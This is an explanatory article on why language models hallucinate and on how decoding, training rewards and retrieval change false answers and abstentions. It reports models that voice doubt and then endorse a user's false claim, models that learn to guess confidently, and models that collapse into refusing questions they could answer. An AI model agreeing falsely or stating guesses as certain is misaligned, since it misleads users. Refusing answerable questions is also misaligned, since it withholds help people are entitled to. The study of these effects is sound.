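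A premise in the prompt is part of the text the walk continues from, so continuations that accept it can be likely whether it is true or false. *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (2026) found that models adopted an unsupported premise when they could use it in the task, but not when it was irrelevant to the task. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) gave 17 models 270 programming requests with false premises, such as software packages that do not exist. Eleven requests misled every model, and about two thirds of all hallucinations contained no sign of doubt.

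A model can be highly confident in an answer that continues from a false premise, so its confidence is little help in identifying questions that rest on one. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) compared 500 questions from Reddit users that rested on a false premise with 500 that did not. Measures of answer confidence separated the two groups with an AUROC of only 0.50 to 0.58 across five models.

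The one-process view explains how these errors arise, but not why a model endorses a false claim despite some sign of a problem. Sathyanathan and colleagues read 240 responses in which two open models had supported false claims. In 57% of them, the model expressed doubt in its reasoning before endorsing the claim in its answer. The researchers suspect that training encourages models to agree with users and to settle on one confident answer. Their explanation is closer to the view that developers reward guessing than to the one-process view.

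### Confident wording without high probability

Many false answers only sound certain, because a model can word an unlikely answer as firmly as a likely one. To study this wording, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, asked five open models 142 factual questions, both in full and with a key detail removed. For example, a question about which tribe Geronimo led became "Of which tribe was this chief?"

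When a question lacked a necessary detail, the models asked for it or declined to answer about a third of the time, and otherwise gave an answer. Of all their wrong answers, 75% contained no hedge such as "I think" or "might". The models hedged 27% of their wrong answers to incomplete questions and 22% of their wrong answers to complete ones, a difference that chance could explain. Hedging was a weak predictor of whether an answer was right, with an AUROC of 0.56, where 0.5 is chance.

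Sadi and colleagues could not see the models' probabilities, so they could not tell which of these answers were high-certainty hallucinations. But a question about an unnamed chief has many possible answers, and a user can't tell that from a plain statement. Rewarding models for guessing explains these plain statements well, since a test that gives no credit for abstaining also gives none for admitting doubt.

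An experiment in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) supports that explanation. The researchers re-asked questions that Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B had answered wrongly, using different wordings, instructions and decoding settings. For 62% of the questions, at least one variation produced the right answer. For 36%, the models were wrong every time and never expressed doubt.

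When the researchers added an instruction to say "I don't know" if uncertain, this second group shrank from 36% to 4%. Most of its questions moved to the group in which the models were never right but expressed doubt at least once, which grew from 2% to 32%. The models could therefore express doubt about most of these questions but had not done so without the instruction. A question moved if the models expressed doubt in even one variation, so the result does not mean that they would reliably abstain. Similarly, a question needed only one right answer to be in the 62% group, so that group may include some lucky guesses.

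The remaining 4% most resemble question C, because the models gave false answers to every variation even when they were free to abstain. Detectors based on uncertainty missed half of these errors.

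## What changes when the decoding rule or the training changes

Changing how the program draws tokens may not remove hallucinations, because a false answer can be the model's most likely one. In the invented examples, the most likely answer is true for question A but false for question B. The table shows how often the program would answer each question falsely under four decoding rules, and the average for a test with equal numbers of both kinds of question.

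| Decoding rule | False answers to A | False answers to B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| T = 2 | 63% | 67% | 65% |
| T = 1 | 60% | 70% | 65% |
| T = 0.5 | 54% | 80% | 67% |
| Greedy | 0% | 100% | 50% |

Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 prevents some errors on A but causes more on B, so the average error rate rises slightly. Greedy decoding has the lowest average error rate because it gets every question like A right. It beats sampling at T = 1 only if more than a third of the questions are like A.

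The accuracy gap between greedy decoding and sampling also depends on how certain the model is. Suppose a calibrated model gives one answer a probability of 0.8 and another 0.2 on each of many questions. Greedy decoding is then right 80% of the time, and sampling at T = 1 is right 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the time. With probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, the gap shrinks to about one percentage point.

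### Temperature and factual errors

In *From Loops to Oops*, Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues (2024) found that temperature clearly affected older models. They asked 95 questions, each with several right answers but no more than 15, and requested 25 answers to each, such as 25 colours in the Olympic rings. At higher temperatures, the open model Pythia-12B repeated itself less but gave more false answers and fewer correct ones. Nucleus sampling had the same effect.

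The test itself explains part of the increase in false answers. The Olympic rings have five colours, so a list of 25 must contain at least 20 repeated or false entries, and reducing repetition leaves more room for false ones. The loss of correct answers is better evidence that sampling can do harm. Ivgi and colleagues suggest that sampling skips some facts that greedy decoding would include. For example, if the first token of a correct fact has a probability of 0.51, greedy decoding always picks it, while sampling misses it almost half the time.

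Temperature made almost no difference to hallucination rates in a harder test of stronger models. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) contains 950 opening questions about law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming, and most of its tests used 500 of them. A second model asked two follow-up questions in each conversation. The tested model had to cite a source for its factual claims, and a program searched the web to check whether the source existed and supported the claim. For programming, the program checked each response as a whole for invented software packages and functions. Claude Opus 4.5 had an average rate of 60.0% at T = 0 and 59.6% at T = 1. The open model GLM-4.7 had rates of 77.1% at T = 0, 77.2% at T = 0.6 and 77.5% at T = 1.

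*Blind Men and the Elephant* reports a similar result for recall of obscure facts. In four open models, the share of questions on which a model gave a wrong answer or no correct one differed by at most 1.4 percentage points between T = 0 and T = 1. The share was lower at T = 0 for three of the models and higher for the fourth.

A calibrated model that was often unsure would have shown a larger gap. These models may give mostly the same answers at both temperatures, or their gains on questions like A may cancel their losses on questions like B. Either way, most of the errors remain when the program stops drawing at random.

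In *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, Roig (2026) concludes that setting the temperature to zero can increase hallucination for most models. In a study with 172 billion tokens of text, Roig, who works for Kamiwaza AI, used a program to write documents from a database of invented facts, then questioned 35 open models about them at temperatures of 0, 0.4, 0.7 and 1.0. Some questions concerned people, things or details that the documents did not mention, so any specific answer was an invention. Across 90 combinations of model, document length and hardware, a temperature of 0 gave the best overall accuracy in 60% of cases, but a higher temperature gave the fewest inventions in 53%.

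The count does not support that conclusion, because three of the four settings were above zero. If temperature had no effect, one of those three would be best about 75% of the time, so 53% favours T = 0 if anything. The effect was also small. The best and worst temperatures for the same model rarely differed by more than 3 percentage points in overall accuracy, while the best and worst models differed by more than 70. But with very long documents, some models fell into endless repetition far more often under greedy decoding (T = 0), in one case 48 times as often as at T = 1.

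Temperatures above the usual range do cause errors, but mostly by making text incoherent rather than by producing more plausible falsehoods. In *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling*, La Rosa (2026) raised the temperature of thirteen open models from 0.7 to 1.3. On a set of multiple-choice questions, six models lost 17 to 38 percentage points of accuracy and the other seven lost at most 10. In the six fragile models, many more responses ran to the length limit or never stated an answer, while the share that finished with a wrong answer stayed flat or fell.

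Top-k, nucleus sampling and similar rules recovered most of the accuracy lost at a temperature of 1.3. At 0.7 and 1.0, none of them improved on plain sampling in the models that had stayed accurate, though the largest apparent gain was 3.3 points. These rules discard improbable tokens, so they don't remove a false answer that has a high probability. La Rosa tested reasoning instead of recall and used only 50 questions from each of two sets, so the effect on factual questions may differ.

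### What a single greedy answer hides

Many tests of language models use one greedy answer per question. Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stochastic CHAOS* that this hides both abilities and failures. Such a test would miss the false answers that the model could give to question A and the true answer it could give to question B. Joshi and colleagues report that models which seemed perfectly reliable on standard prompts often failed when the prompts were reworded or reordered, and that some harmful responses appeared only in repeated samples.

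Greedy decoding is also less repeatable in practice than in theory. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can slightly change the result, and a busy server may change that order depending on what other users are asking. Joshi and colleagues give the example of a recipe that continues with "eggs" at a probability of 0.500 or "butter" at 0.499. A tiny rounding difference can make "butter" the more probable word, and the rest of the text then follows from it. They also cite research by Atil and colleagues in which a model's accuracy on the same test varied by double-digit percentages between runs at T = 0.

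### Sampling rules designed for facts

Ordinary nucleus sampling uses the same threshold at every step. In 2022, Lee and colleagues proposed factual nucleus sampling, which assumes that a model is more likely to invent something late in a sentence, so it narrows the choice of tokens there. *REAL Sampling* (Chang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) points out that this assumption may fail in some languages and in program code.

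Their own method tries to recognise when a wide choice of tokens is safe. A model may give many tokens a similar probability because it can't tell who wrote a film's screenplay, or because a new sentence could begin in many ways. Only the first case is dangerous. To distinguish them, Chang and colleagues used the fact that larger models trained on the same text are usually more certain. They measured the entropy of the next-token distribution in Pythia models of different sizes and extrapolated to an infinitely large model. The difference between the model's own entropy and the extrapolated one, d, estimates how much of its uncertainty comes from its own limits. The program then sets the threshold for nucleus sampling to

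p = e^(−d/τ)

where τ is a setting that trades accuracy against variety. If d is 0, the program keeps every token. If d and τ are both 1, it keeps only the top tokens up to a total probability of 0.37. A very small network estimates d at each step, which made generation about 11% slower.

With Pythia 6.9B, the method produced more factual text than ordinary nucleus sampling at the same level of variety. Chang and colleagues also combined it with contrastive decoding, which favours tokens that a large model rates more highly than a small one does. The combination was more factual than greedy decoding. On 100 prompts, human judges found the combination more factual than nucleus sampling in 35.5% of cases and less factual in 21.5%. They found the method on its own more factual than nucleus sampling in 26% of cases and less factual in 20.5%, a difference that chance could explain.

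Chang and colleagues prove that a perfect version of their method could exclude every false token, but only if the model's most likely tokens are true. That assumption holds for question A and fails for B and C. The method also doesn't help with facts that no model could learn. If a birthday appears nowhere in the training text, a larger model would be just as uncertain about it, so d would be near 0 and the program would still let the model guess.

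*Control the Temperature* (2025) describes a similar idea for arithmetic. Sampling tends to cause errors at particular numbers in a solution, where only a few tokens can be right, so a program could restrict the choice at those points. The analysis covers only solutions that greedy decoding got right, so, as on question A, departing from the most likely token could only do harm.

### How training makes "I don't know" likely

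Training can change the probabilities themselves. In the reinforcement learning methods used for this purpose, a program samples a group of responses to each question and scores them against the known answer. It then adjusts the parameters to make responses with above-average scores more likely and the others less likely.

*KARL* (2026) trained a model under different scoring rules, a comparison missing from Kalai and colleagues' argument about rewarded guessing. When only right answers earned a reward, abstentions fell to zero early in training while accuracy kept rising. When a right answer earned 1 point, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −1, abstentions rose rapidly and accuracy declined.

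*TIAR* (2026) analyses this three-way reward, which comes from a 2025 method called TruthRL. The reward favours abstaining whenever an answer is less than 50% likely to be right, as Kalai and colleagues' penalty of 1 does.

A simplified calculation shows how the reward turns into a likely path. Suppose that a model says "I don't know" 5% of the time and answers 95% of the time. It can recognise what kind of question it faces, but not which answer is true. Ideal training multiplies the old probability of each choice by

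e^(average reward/β)

and rescales the results to add up to 1. The number β sets how strongly training holds the model to its old behaviour, and is 0.1 in this example. On questions like A, an answer earns 0.40 − 0.60 = −0.20 on average, so the weight of answering shrinks from 0.95 to 0.95 × e^(−2) ≈ 0.13. Abstention earns 0 and keeps its weight of 0.05. After rescaling, "I don't know" has a probability of 28%. On questions like B the same calculation gives 74%, and on questions like C it gives 99.8%. The model has not learned a single new answer, but most of its paths on B and C now end in an abstention.

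Stating a penalty in the question would not stop such a confident model from answering C. Training, by contrast, compares the answer with the truth and penalises it for being false. This helps on new questions only if the network can detect their resemblance to C from something other than its own confidence. Cheang and colleagues trained a model to decline to answer, but it seldom declined when a strong association had misled it.

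A model must also sometimes abstain before the program can reward it for abstaining. If "I don't know" has a probability of 0.01, a group of eight samples contains it only about 8% of the time. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that first training the model on examples of abstention can help if done carefully. Instructions are less reliable. When Ivgi and colleagues told instruction-tuned models to list only facts they were sure of, nearly all of them gave more false answers than before.

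### The cost in right answers

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) trained Qwen3-8B, an open model that originally made many errors and rarely abstained, with a reward that favours expressing uncertainty over giving a wrong answer. Among the questions the model still answered, accuracy rose from 22.3% to 40.2% on PopQA, a set of factual questions, and from 49.4% to 60.9% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. The total number of right answers fell by less than 15%.

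If the original model answered every PopQA question, these figures imply that it gave about 22 right and 78 wrong answers per 100 questions. After losing at most 15% of its right answers, it would have at least 19 left. At an accuracy of 40.2%, it would also give 28 to 33 wrong answers. Training would thus have removed 45 to 50 wrong answers and no more than three or four right ones. About three in five of the remaining answers were still wrong.

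The harm can be much greater if abstention takes over. *KARL* traces this problem to questions on which every sampled response is either wrong or an abstention. In such a group the abstentions score best, so each update makes them more likely. If the model comes to abstain in every sample, all the responses get the same score and training no longer favours any of them. The model can then keep abstaining, even on questions it could have answered. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) analyses this collapse mathematically and notes that several other projects ran into parts of it.

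Researchers have tried several remedies:

- *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* varies the size of the reward for abstaining. Moderate rewards cut wrong answers without a severe loss of accuracy, particularly in larger models.
- *TIAR* makes the reward depend on the share p of sampled answers that are right. Abstaining earns 1 if every answer is wrong, 0 if half are right and −1 if all are right. The threshold stays at 50%, but the difference between abstaining and answering is twice as large as under the fixed reward, so the model has more reason to answer easy questions.
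- *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) uses an adjustable reward for models that search for documents, and adds a penalty to stop abstention from taking over.

A model can also give its best answer along with a confidence, q, so that the user can decide whether to rely on it. Damani and colleagues developed a reward of this kind in 2025. It combines a reward for being right with the Brier score, which penalises a right answer by (1 − q)² and a wrong one by q². If the answer has a probability p of being right, the average penalty is

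p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²

This is lowest when q equals p. A model that is right on 4% of questions like C therefore does best by reporting a confidence of 0.04, whatever probability it gives to the answer. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* adds that being right must count for more than accurate confidence. Otherwise a model could do better on hard questions by giving an obviously wrong answer with a confidence of zero, which carries no penalty.

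### Adding documents to the context

Retrieval changes the text from which the walk begins and leaves the model's parameters unchanged. A program searches for documents related to the question and adds them to the prompt. A model that gives "Oker" a low probability when the prompt contains only the question about Braunschweig's river may give it a very high probability when the prompt also contains a page that names the river.

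The effect can be large. Fan and colleagues cite a score of 95.1% for GPT-5 on SimpleQA with thinking and web search enabled. Their own test is harder because the answers are long and the facts often appear only in the full text of a paper or guideline. The table shows the hallucination rates of two models with and without search.

| Model | Law | Research | Medicine | Programming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
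| GPT-5.2 with thinking | 33.5% | 75.3% | 74.0% | 32.2% | 53.8% |
| The same, with search | 35.6% | 52.6% | 48.8% | 15.8% | 38.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8% | 84.0% | 85.6% | 25.7% | 60.0% |
| The same, with search | 33.0% | 29.6% | 29.2% | 29.0% | 30.2% |

Search halved Claude's average error rate. On research questions, most of the remaining errors involved real sources that did not support the claim. With search, Claude's rate of false or incorrect references fell from 38.6% to 7.0%, and its rate of unsupported content fell from 83.9% to 29.5%. GPT-5.2 improved almost as much on references, from 28.1% to 6.4%, but 51.6% of its claims still had unsupported content. Fan and colleagues think unsupported content remained common partly because the models could not open many of the papers, which were PDF files.

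A model given the right document in its prompt can still invent information that the document leaves out. In Roig's tests, Llama 3.1 70B correctly answered 90% of questions about facts in a single document but invented answers to 53% of questions about missing information. With about 32,000 tokens of documents and the most favourable settings, the best model invented answers to 1.2% of questions about missing information, and the median model to about 25%. The rate usually rose with the amount of text. For GLM 4.6, it rose from 7% at 32,000 tokens to about 70% at 200,000.

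These results qualify the argument by Quattrociocchi and colleagues that retrieval makes a system more convincing without adding to its knowledge. Search made far more of Claude's claims agree with real sources, so it improved more than the wording. Retrieval still leaves the parameters unchanged, though, and a model may misreport what it has retrieved.

### Hallucination and abstention rates in 2026

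A model's hallucination rate depends heavily on the questions, so a single figure means little. According to Fan and colleagues, OpenAI reported in August 2025 that the GPT-5 family's rate was as low as about 1% on LongFact, which asks for long answers on well-documented topics. On *HalluHard*, GPT-5 with thinking had a rate of 64.8%. Both rates were measured without web search. The models Fan and colleagues tested in February 2026 date from late 2025, and newer ones have since appeared.

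*Blind Men and the Elephant* tested some of these newer models in August 2026 with 1,094 questions about obscure facts. The models had no access to search and were told to say so if they did not know an answer. The table shows how often each model gave a wrong answer or no correct one.

| Model | Failed questions |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 2.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.8% |
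| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 6.0% |

These failure rates may include honest "I don't know" answers as well as hallucinations. A model can also pass with a false answer, because the questions concern facts on which sources disagree and either version counts as correct. For example, a model passes whether it dates Mother Teresa's birth to 26 or 27 August 1910.

Abstention rates vary even more than error rates between models of similar strength. In the February 2026 experiment by Kalai and colleagues, the shares of right and wrong answers imply that Gemini 3 Pro abstained on about 1% of SimpleQA questions, Grok 4 on 4%, GPT-5 on 7% and Claude Opus 4.5 on 33%.

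Whether a model abstains also depends on the subject of the question. Fan and colleagues asked 350 short questions, some about invented artworks and papers and others about real but obscure ones. The models abstained more often on the invented items and hallucinated more often about the real ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that a guess about an obscure work has some chance of being right because the training text contains some trace of the work, while it contains no trace of an invented one. Abstaining on invented items is a marked change from the older base models that Ivgi and colleagues tested. When asked to list the works of nonexistent manga artists, the Pythia models never abstained, and the larger ones invented more titles than the smaller ones.

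### Generation or knowledge

Small changes in temperature had little effect on how often the models tested in 2026 gave false answers. The effect would have been large if most false answers came from unlucky sampling, so most of them come from the probabilities the model assigns. This is consistent with the argument by Quattrociocchi and colleagues that decoding settings add no objective tied to truth. The results are evidence only against the simpler idea that a safer way of drawing tokens would fix the problem.

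Search halved Claude's hallucination rate by supplying facts that the model lacked or could not recall, without changing its parameters or the way it draws tokens. Missing information therefore causes many false statements, which makes it harder to maintain that hallucination is a property of generation and not of knowledge.

Training largely determines whether a model is more likely to respond to a gap in what it has learned by inventing an answer or by saying "I don't know". In *KARL*, rewarding only right answers made a model more accurate but also eliminated its abstentions, so it made a false statement on every question it still got wrong. The training in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* led a model to give slightly fewer right answers and far fewer false ones. Missing information alone therefore doesn't explain why models make false statements.
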